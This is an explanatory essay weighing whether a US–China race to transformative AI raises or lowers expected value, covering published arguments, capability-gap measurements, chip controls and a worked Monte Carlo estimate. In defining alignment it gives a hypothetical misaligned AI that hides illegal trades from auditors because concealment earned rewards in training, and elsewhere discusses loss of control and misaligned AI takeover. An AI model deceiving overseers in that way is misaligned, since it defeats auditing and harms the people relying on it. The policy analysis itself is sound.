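# Would a US–China race to transformative AI make the outcome better or worse?

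## The question and the two opposing cases

The United States and the People's Republic of China (PRC) are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Many people who build AI expect it to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, some of them within a few years. American officials, company heads and researchers disagree about whether the United States should try to develop such powerful AI before the PRC does or hold back.

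The simplest argument for racing is that if the United States stops, the PRC will build transformative AI first. The simplest argument against it is that being first does not help if nobody can control the AI. Both can be true, so the choice depends on how likely each bad outcome is and how much an American decision to race would change the odds.

### Terms

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that could do the work of most scientists and engineers, so that decades of research took a few years, would qualify. Many writers use the related terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence (ASI). In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex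 goals on its own over long periods. ASI is AI far more capable than people in almost every domain.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. For example, if a company tells a misaligned system to raise profits within the law, the system might hide illegal trades from the auditors because hiding things happened to earn it good scores in training.

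P(doom) is the probability that TAI causes an existential catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent loss of human control. An estimate of it means little unless its conditions are stated. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022. She reported in Time the next year that nearly half of them saw at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence were built. That estimate assumes only that the technology is built. Judging the effect of a race requires narrower estimates, such as p(doom) if the United States builds TAI first after a race, or if the PRC builds it first without one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends heavily on what builders and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed.

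In a race, each state develops transformative AI faster than it otherwise would because it fears the other will get there first. Washington would be racing if it waived a six-month safety test because it believed Beijing was three months behind. Two firms that rush out products to win customers are competing, but they are not racing in this sense.

A policy's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A policy with a 20% chance of catastrophe, worth 0, and an 80% chance of a future worth 100 has an expected value of 80. A safer policy with a 10% chance of catastrophe has a lower expected value, 72, if the future without catastrophe is worth 80, but a higher one, 85.5, if that future is worth 95.

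### What an estimate needs

The barest estimate has two possible winners and scores catastrophe as zero:

```
EV(policy) = P(US first)  x [1 - p(doom if US first)]  x V(US-led future)
           + P(PRC first) x [1 - p(doom if PRC first)] x V(PRC-led future)
```

The estimator calculates this twice, once for racing and once for holding back, because the policy can change both who develops TAI first and how dangerous its arrival is. A fuller version adds two outcomes. The two states might agree to slow down, in which case TAI is developed later and more carefully, or not at all. They might also go to war before either has it.

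If p(doom) is the same whoever arrives first, with or without a race, the survival terms in the formula cancel out. Racing is then better whenever it makes the better leader more likely to arrive first, whether p(doom) is 1% or 90%. So a high p(doom) is not by itself an argument against racing. Opponents of racing have to show that it raises the risk, or that restraint could lead to nobody building TAI until it is safe. Supporters have to show that, if humanity survives, the future would be better under one leader than the other. Otherwise there would be no reason to accept any extra risk to influence who arrives first.

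### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the case at length in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power. He expects billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human one, to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so that a state that had them a year or two early would overwhelm a state that did not. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He thinks the advantage could extend even to nuclear weapons, with swarms of tiny drones finding and sabotaging them. If AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), he thinks a lead of only months might be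 enough.

The Gulf War shows only that a technological lead wins battles against a state without nuclear weapons. Mateusz, who analysed the argument for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to achieve its political aims. Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear forces is conjecture about technology that nobody has built. His argument depends heavily on that claim, because a loser that kept its nuclear weapons could still deter the winner.

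His next premise is that the PRC can compete. Writing in 2024, he judged Chinese models to be at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought the PRC could make good enough chips and build power stations much faster than the United States. He noted that in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought it could also steal what it lacked, either the key algorithms or a finished model. He conceded that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might stifle AI as a threat to its rule, but said he would not count on it.

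Another concern is what the PRC would do with transformative AI. Past dictatorships ended because soldiers mutinied, rulers lost wars or people revolted. Aschenbrenner argues that a robotic army and police force under one leader, with AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, would remove nearly all of those threats, so a regime could lock in its power permanently. He says his argument does not depend on American values being better. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

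He also takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and wants the lead partly so that the United States has time to work on safety. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because governments alarmed enough to take the safety risk seriously would also see how much they could gain by breaking it. He would have the United States offer the PRC a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The PRC would accept safety rules in exchange for non-interference and a share of the benefits.

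Aschenbrenner is therefore arguing for a long American lead, and he agrees with his opponents that a close race is the most dangerous arrangement. But racing may not produce a long lead. He says himself that the PRC can easily infiltrate American laboratories, and as long as it can, an American sprint also speeds up the PRC. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the same objection to his argument. They place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where only level five holds off the best-resourced states. A long lead also provides protection only if the leader is willing to stop while ahead.

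Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed a milder version called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to build military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei called this his "current guess". He wanted democracies to set the terms because he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy on its own, and thought that better surveillance and propaganda might well help autocrats.

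In the same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Mateusz relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's objection that the Commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The objection matters because the recommendation is urgent on the assumption that China is already racing.

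Another argument for speed is that slowing AI would also slow alignment research, so the delay would add little safety. Researchers cannot easily tell whether what they learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones, and strong systems may one day do alignment research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument fairly, though they reject racing. OpenAI's 2023 alignment plan relied on building an automated alignment researcher, but the company disbanded the team responsible for it in 2024.

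Amodei has since moved part of the way towards the other camp. In September 2026, he called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He still argues that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chip exports (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). President Donald Trump opposes slowing down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

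### The case against racing

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described two responses to the fear of a machine that could seize the world. People can build their own first and hope it behaves, or they can try to stop anyone from building one while its behaviour is in doubt. She thought the second deserved at least some consideration.

In her Time article "AI Is Not an Arms Race" (2023), Grace argues that the comparison with weapons is misleading. In a classic arms race, either side could in theory get ahead and win, but in a race to build AI, the winner may be the AI itself. Whether to hurry then depends on facts that the phrase "arms race" takes for granted: how much safety going slower adds, whether one side's safety work also protects the other, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows when one more party speeds up, and how the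 others will respond. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice and drown everyone, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that even if people are racing, as they say they are, racing may not serve their interests. Grace compares them to several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to finish before its enemies do. Any of the horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are hauling is no reason for a city to want the largest horse in its own square. This matters because people use the race to excuse imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination, and both excuses depend on the incentives favouring speed. The analogy does not show that the incentives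 favour caution, but it does show that someone needs to check which they favour.

The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024, also titled "The Hopium Wars"), arguing that Amodei's proposal is against American national security interests regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical views. In the central passage, which Mateusz reproduces, Tegmark writes that a Western entente "virtually guarantees" that the PRC will race too, and that both sides will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

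In the formula above, this means setting both survival terms close to zero. If they are that low and the PRC would build the system anyway, American restraint doesn't prevent the catastrophe, because the PRC would cause it instead. Restraint helps only if it keeps the PRC from finishing the system or gives someone time to make it safe. Tegmark's claim that an American race would provoke a Chinese one is part of the case that restraint would work, but the claim that American restraint would bring Chinese restraint is separate and needs its own evidence.

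Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer the most systematic argument against racing, and they grant most of what its advocates believe. They list four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination; that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that some rival is racing or will. Even so, they argue, racing makes several catastrophes more likely, and alignment would prevent only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. A group with perfectly obedient AI could still use it to seize power. A rival could start a war to avoid being dominated. Rapid disruptions could accumulate until societies collapse, or competitive pressure could lead people to hand over control gradually. The main defences against these are laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop,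 and more capable models cannot provide that time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim that speed helps alignment research, using a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe while its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Tests can warn it that it is about to cross that level, but the warning helps only if the developer can stop, which is hard in a race. They add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to work with the systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. This is a good answer to the idea that delay doesn't help, but how much it helps is still open. Half the time might be enough, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody knows how much work alignment needs.

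They also doubt that winning the race would let a state dominate its rival. A state with very advanced AI might dominate a rival that has today's systems but not one that is a single step behind. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage.

To put the argument together they score the outcomes for one state, and revise the scores as they go:

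| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage | After counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of scores is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. The last column is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy by the third set of scores, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious player would still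 race. The argument therefore depends mainly on the last step, where the gains from cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to treat the numbers only as a ranking. If the scores in the last column are treated as real quantities, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three.

In the bottom row, on all four sets of scores, a state that is certain its rival will race does better to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether it should, because their scores leave out the possibility that human extinction is far worse than a rival's domination. They also call such certainty unrealistic. In mid-2025 they saw no race under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers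 published their models for anyone to use. Trump's words of September 2026 make that assessment seem dated, although a president's slogan is weak evidence of what either state is spending.

The scores measure a state's own interest, not the world's. A state that loses everything scores 0 in the table even if the winner goes on to govern well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe their arguments also count against racing on moral grounds, but someone who wants the best outcome for everybody would have to rescore the bottom row and might not give it a 0.

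### Which quantity each premise concerns

| Quantity | Premises of the case for racing | Premises of the case against |
|---|---|---|
| Who arrives first | The PRC can catch up, and will arrive first if the United States stops | The PRC may not be racing, and can steal much of what an American sprint produces |
| p(doom) under each leader | A careful American leader will spend its lead on safety | AI that nobody can control is equally dangerous whoever builds it |
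| Effect of a race on p(doom) | Alignment research needs the most capable systems, so delay buys little | Haste leaves less time at each level of capability and makes stopping harder |
| Value of each surviving future | A dictatorship with superintelligence could last forever | The winner may not dominate, and any small group with such power could abuse it |
| Chance of agreement | Either side gains too much by cheating, until one has plainly won | Rivals can talk, verify and enforce, and racing spoils the chance |
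| Chance of war | A close race tempts both sides to strike first, and a long lead avoids this | Fear of being dominated gives the loser a motive for preventive war |

Both cases largely omit how careful the PRC would be without a race. Aschenbrenner mentions that it might be less cautious than the United States. Grace describes people who imagine a Chinese laboratory that makes no attempt to avoid substantial risks, but she neither endorses nor tests the idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the two states identical scores. None of them offers a figure, though one can determine whether racing is the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is certain to arrive first if it races, with a p(doom) of 30%, and that the PRC is certain to arrive first if there is no race, with a p(doom) of 10%. If a surviving US-led future is worth 100, racing has an expected value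 of 70. Holding back has the same expected value if a surviving PRC-led future is worth about 78. If the PRC without a race were no safer than the United States in one, that future would have to be worth 100.

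## Deciding what racing is compared with

"Holding back" can mean several different policies, and under some of them the PRC doesn't build TAI first. Anyone making an estimate has to pick one policy before putting in any numbers.

Under unilateral restraint, the United States stops or slows down regardless of what the PRC does. In the extreme version, American laboratories stop building stronger models and the PRC develops transformative AI alone. In a much milder version, the United States uses some months of its lead for safety work and still gets there first. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly for this purpose, and Amodei's position of September 2026 is close to this version.

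Under conditional restraint, the United States slows down only as long as the PRC does. The two states could also build TAI in a joint project, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Or the United States could give up building TAI and threaten the PRC with conventional military force if the PRC went ahead.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what racing is compared with. Suppose a race has a p(doom) of 25% whoever wins, the United States wins 80% of the time, and a surviving future is worth 100 if the United States leads and 70 if the PRC does. Racing then has an expected value of 70.5.

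| Alternative to racing | Invented assumptions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping unilaterally | The PRC is certain to arrive first, with a p(doom) of 15% | 59.5 |
| Slowing within the lead | The US chance of arriving first falls to 70%, and p(doom) falls to 18% | 74.6 |
| Conditional restraint | 30% chance that the PRC slows too, which cuts p(doom) to 10% and leaves the US chance at 80%; otherwise the race resumes and the US chance is 70% | 73.2 |
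| Joint project | 15% chance of a project with a p(doom) of 5% and a future worth 95; otherwise the race resumes and the US chance is 70% | 71.6 |
| Restraint backed by threats | 70% chance that the PRC slows, as under conditional restraint; 25% chance that it builds TAI alone; 5% chance of war, scored as 0 | 74.1 |

Racing scores 11 points higher than stopping unilaterally, but lower than the other four options. On these numbers, slowing within the lead is worthwhile if it brings p(doom) below about 22.5%, and conditional restraint is worthwhile if the PRC has at least a 14% chance of slowing too. The result for threats is less robust. If the chance of war is 10% instead of 5%, and the chance of success is five points lower, the expected value of threats falls to 69.9, below that of racing. Other inputs would give a different ranking, but an argument that racing beats stopping is not enough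 to show that it beats any of the other four options.

In 2024, a numerical model compared a race with a world in which the United States did not compete while the PRC built TAI. Readers objected that few advocates of a pause propose this. One reader guessed that most of them want a pause that tests whether the PRC will cooperate, and would lift it if the PRC refused. An advocate of an international project thought a one-sided pause might make a treaty less likely, because the PRC would have less reason to negotiate if it expected no American competition. Another reader favoured threatening force but admitted that this was politically unlikely.

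The modeller replied that the analysis was not directed at people who held such views, but that some people did seem to favour stopping unilaterally. They might be right if the inputs were slightly different, and the modeller wanted to find out whether they were. The modeller also agreed that the answer could reverse if the American lead were longer and TAI closer, because the United States could then use its lead to reduce risk.

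Nobody in that exchange had counted the advocates, so the claim about what most of them want is a guess. But the reply concedes the main point. The model covers unilateral stopping, and its result can't be applied to conditional restraint or to slowing down while keeping the lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

The US can slow down and still stay ahead only if its lead is long enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. When the data end, in December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, while the best Chinese models were at about 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April.

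According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months since January 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, whereas the developer of a closed model controls access. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, so this comparison overlaps with one between Chinese and US models. The two still differ, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed, as Alibaba has done with some of its own.

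UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability. The institute, a British government body, tested advanced models on 70 short tasks and several longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The gap has narrowed since 2025, when the institute measured it at six to ten months for most of the year. The institute cautions against using this result to predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

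In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a broader test of DeepSeek V4, using nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI had put DeepSeek's V4-Pro five months behind on its short hacking tasks. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Two of CAISI's benchmarks were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions.

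Then Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead. The evidence Axios cites is that Kimi K3 did better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or program that users see.

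UK AISI and CAISI tested the same model, Kimi K3, together and found it well behind the leading American models on hacking. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in one simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. CAISI warns that its overall hacking score for Kimi K3 is less certain than its scores for other models, because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A model can be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at breaking into networks, so both findings can be right, but neither measures the general lead.

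Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the best American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart in Stanford University's AI Index. A difference in scores does not convert directly into months, because when many models score near the top of a test, a small difference can correspond to a long delay.

Even a figure in months depends on how an analyst compares the models. Companies release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an American one. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can match the Chinese model to the American model just above it or just below it, or, as scaling01 prefers, fit smooth lines to both countries' results and compare those. If a Chinese model fell between Opus 4.5 of November 2025 and Opus 4.6 of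 February 2026, matching it to one rather than the other would change the estimated gap by about three months.

As of mid-2026, four to eight months is a reasonable range for the US lead in released models. The 2024 model assumed about a year. The true lead could be longer or shorter because companies may have stronger systems they have not released. The lead could also change before TAI is developed. If TAI takes far more computing power than current systems, Chinese laboratories' shortage of advanced chips could put them years further behind.

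A lead of this length doesn't provide much safety. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner had in mind would cut an eight-month lead to two months. If the lead were four months, the pause would put the PRC ahead unless the PRC also slowed down.

### Whether the PRC is racing

Some Chinese companies say they are aiming for superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to it, ending with AI that improves itself and surpasses people. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek is extending its models beyond text because it believes AGI requires this.

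The Chinese state talks mostly about using AI. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, but no date for reaching superintelligence. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping emphasised openness and sharing AI with developing countries. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of the conference account, takes this as an implicit rejection of the idea that a few months' lead is decisive. She may be right, but openness also suits a country that is behind, because free models win users away from the leader, so China might value openness less if it took the lead.

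In his book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no obvious sign of racing in China's public statements or actions. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so this does not independently confirm that paper's view.

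Public statements are weak evidence of whether a government is racing, since one that was racing in secret could make the same speeches. Its spending and purchases are harder to fake. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and about $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. The gap is very large, though these figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China. When the US began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government rejected them, apparently to protect its own chipmakers. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would probably have taken the chips.

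Other evidence counts against the argument from openness. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although laboratory heads told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models. If Beijing does start withholding its best models, the argument will become much weaker.

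On balance, the PRC does not seem to be speeding up its pursuit of superintelligence out of fear that the United States will get there first. But Chinese laboratories do regard AGI as one long-term goal among several, and according to Graylin they generally define it as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". AI that could do most human work would be transformative on the definition used here, so the PRC would probably still reach TAI if the United States stopped, though perhaps with less urgency than American officials assume.

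### How an American slowdown would affect Chinese speed

People who argue for racing often assume that China will reach transformative AI on the same date whatever the United States does. Proponents of the fast-follower argument disagree. They think Chinese laboratories advance largely by reproducing what American laboratories have already done, so if the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to reproduce and would slow down too.

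Suppose that transformative AI is 24 months away at the current US pace, that China is seven months behind and would keep that pace in a race, and that the United States halves its speed.

| How Chinese laboratories advance | PRC arrives if the US keeps its pace | PRC arrives if the US halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Only by following, always seven months behind | Month 31 | Month 55 |
| Entirely on their own | Month 31 | Month 31 |
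| By following until they catch up, then alone at three quarters of the pace | Month 31 | Month 37 |

The United States would arrive in month 24 at full pace and in month 48 at half pace. At the slower pace, if the PRC can only follow, the United States still arrives seven months ahead, and the world has two more years to work on safety. If the PRC needs no help, it overtakes the United States in month 14 and arrives 17 months earlier. In that case, any American delay of more than seven months loses the lead. In the mixed case, the slowdown delays the PRC by only about six months, so the PRC still arrives first.

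Chinese models have stayed behind American ones throughout the period that Epoch covers, usually by less than a year. This fits the idea that Chinese developers are following American ones by imitating them, but it doesn't prove it, because independent research with fewer chips would produce the same pattern.

Distillation is more direct evidence. A developer distills a stronger model by training a new one on its outputs, so the new model picks up abilities that were expensive to develop the first time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, presumably because American companies make their public models refuse many hacking requests, so a copier sees few good examples. Distillation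 would explain why the model is strong at web pages and weak at hacking, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking. The accusation also comes from a government with an interest in the matter.

Even where distillation works, it mainly helps a developer catch up. A laboratory that trains only on another's outputs has little left to learn from them once it reaches the same level, and must then find improvements itself. Distillation is therefore better evidence for the table's mixed case than for its pure follower. It also depends on what American companies release. They could withhold their strongest models while continuing to develop them, which would deprive copiers of training material without slowing American research. A slowdown in American research would do little to slow Chinese developers at first if they still had several months of released American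 work to absorb.

Chinese laboratories also have strengths of their own. Chinese researchers wrote 41% of the top AI papers, the largest share of any country, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index. Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips rather than Nvidia's. Z.ai can also raise money, and its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI (2026). If the Americans stopped publishing and releasing models, companies like this would probably continue. Nobody knows how much slower they would be, and the three-quarters figure in the table is also a guess.

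The United States can restrict China's access to chips whether or not it slows its own laboratories. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used some in Southeast Asia. To compensate for its weaker chips, Huawei links as many as 8,192 of them into one system, which can speed up training but does less to lower the cost of running a finished model. Triolo, who also wrote part of the conference account, expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia hardware as long as it can get thousands of Blackwells.

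An American slowdown without chip controls could therefore backfire. If American laboratories bought fewer chips, Nvidia and the owners of foreign data centres would have more to sell or rent to Chinese customers. If controls covered both sold and rented chips, the slowdown would be more likely to hold China back. Graylin thinks the existing controls hamper Chinese companies and that no frontier developer is fully evading them. But he also thinks Chinese companies have adapted so thoroughly that tightening the controls further would achieve less.

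The United States may not have this influence for long. Chinese contacts told Graylin that China is about five years from a usable domestic version of the most advanced chipmaking machines, but projections in Congress have it making chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Those chips would be well behind today's best, though Chinese companies could link many of them together. An estimator who expects TAI in 2027 can assume that Chinese laboratories will still rely on foreign chips then, but one who expects it in the mid-2030s should give much more weight to the row of the table in which they need no help.

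## A worked estimate with numbers

Most arguments for and against racing don't include figures. The blogger niplav (2024) supplied some in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* because he was frustrated by debates in which neither side said how likely or how bad each outcome was. Readers criticised his model for comparing a race with a unilateral stop, which few people propose.

A Monte Carlo model such as his gives each uncertain input a range of possible values. A computer picks a value for each input at random and calculates the result. After many thousands of runs, the average result is the estimate, and the spread of results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the result.

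The inputs are guesses by one person, niplav, who told a reader that he chose them to reflect the median reader's perspective. His own p(doom) was far higher, at about 55%. The result surprised him because he had expected the model to favour holding back.

### The inputs

The only countries in the model are the United States and the PRC. Extinction scores 0, and a future in which MAGIC builds TAI first with no time pressure scores 1 on average. Other futures are scored relative to that one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a global moratorium that would bar everyone except MAGIC from training AI above a set amount of computing power. niplav assumes that a future led by MAGIC would be better than extinction, but doesn't claim that it would be good.

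| Who builds TAI first | Mean p(doom) | Mean value if humanity survives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | Median of about 2037 |
| The PRC, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | One year behind the United States |
| The PRC, without a race | 15% | 0.85 | Four years later than in a race |
| MAGIC | 2% | 1 | 20 years later than the United States in a race |

He gives no argument for the 10%, beyond wanting figures a typical reader might accept. He puts the PRC's risk in a race higher because alignment seems to get less attention there. He also thinks discussion of AI in many East Asian countries dwells on whether machines are conscious, which he considers a distraction from the danger.

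He doesn't go above 20% because he thinks success at alignment depends mostly on how easy the problem is and only a little on how hard people try. He also strongly endorses another writer's argument that the Chinese state acts more like a single agent than the American one. According to that argument, if Xi Jinping decided that AGI threatened human survival, his view could spread through the state and lead to strict limits on development, whereas the same concern from an American president would become a partisan dispute. He gives less weight to the same writer's claim that China handled Covid better than the West. He also thinks Chinese education favours science and engineering, which would help officials tell real solutions from false ones.

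These are broad impressions of two political systems, and someone else with the same impressions could have arrived at 15% or 30%. niplav says he knows much less about the competence of the Chinese government and Chinese researchers than about their American counterparts, so he gives the PRC's p(doom) a larger standard deviation, about 14 percentage points compared with about seven for the US.

Without a race, he assumes that the PRC would be less reckless and would spend more time and effort on alignment, though it would still do worse than the United States. He therefore lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, a reduction of a quarter. He offers no evidence for the size of this cut. He keeps it modest because he doubts that effort matters much, but his 2% estimate for MAGIC implies that care and time can achieve a great deal. He keeps MAGIC's p(doom) above zero because he regards any attempt to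 build TAI as risky.

The values depend on his view that it may not matter much in the long run which country is in charge when TAI arrives. He rates a PRC-led future slightly higher without a race because there would be more time to reflect on moral questions, consult the Chinese population and reverse attempts to seize power.

niplav based the dates on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 her median estimate of the first year anyone could afford to train TAI was 2052, and she later moved it to 2037. He approximated the later estimate by combining two bell curves. The first, with 70% of the weight, is centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, and the second, with the other 30%, is centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years. For the PRC in a race, he used the same combined curve, shifted one year later.

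His one-year lead is longer than the four-to-eight-month lead of mid-2026, but the gap could widen again if computing power decides the race, as AI Futures Project's *why america wins* argues. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and its advantage is growing.

niplav expects the PRC to take four more years without a race because it would be in less of a hurry. This delay has no effect on the expected values, and nor do the 20 years he adds for MAGIC, because the formula counts only who arrives first, whether humanity survives and how good the future is. He considers separately whether a few more years of the present world would be good or bad. He thinks life after TAI would probably be far better, but he points out that the Neolithic revolution was arguably bad for the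 people who lived through it.

### The calculation

The formula applies to any estimate with two possible winners. Without a race, it has only one term, because in the model the PRC is then certain to build TAI first.

```
EV(race)    = P(US first)  x [1 - p(doom if US wins race)]  x V(US-led, race)
            + P(PRC first) x [1 - p(doom if PRC wins race)] x V(PRC-led, race)

EV(no race) = [1 - p(doom if PRC, no race)] x V(PRC-led, no race)
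```

Anyone can check the averages without running the simulation. The computer picks each p(doom) independently of the value it is multiplied by, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. niplav left the multiplication to the computer, but by hand his means give:

```
US wins a race:           0.90 x 0.95 = 0.855
PRC wins a race:          0.80 x 0.80 = 0.640
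PRC builds TAI, no race:  0.85 x 0.85 = 0.7225
```

Comparing the two sets of dates gives the United States about a 53% chance of arriving first. The odds are surprisingly close to even for a state with a year's lead because the model picks the American and Chinese dates separately, and each can fall anywhere across several decades. In 49% of runs, both dates come from the earlier bell curve, and the United States is first in 56% of those. When only one state's date comes from the earlier curve, that state usually arrives first, and it is equally likely to be either one. niplav noticed that picking the dates separately makes the gap between the two arrivals larger than a real lead would be, but he hadn't found an easy way to fix it.

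With that probability, the comparison is:

```
EV(race)    = 0.533 x 0.855 + 0.467 x 0.640 = about 0.755
EV(no race) =                                 about 0.72
Advantage of racing =                         about 0.03
```

His simulation printed averages of 0.7544 for racing and 0.7217 for not racing. The code mislabels 0.7544 as the value without a race, but that number comes from the racing formula and matches the hand calculation.

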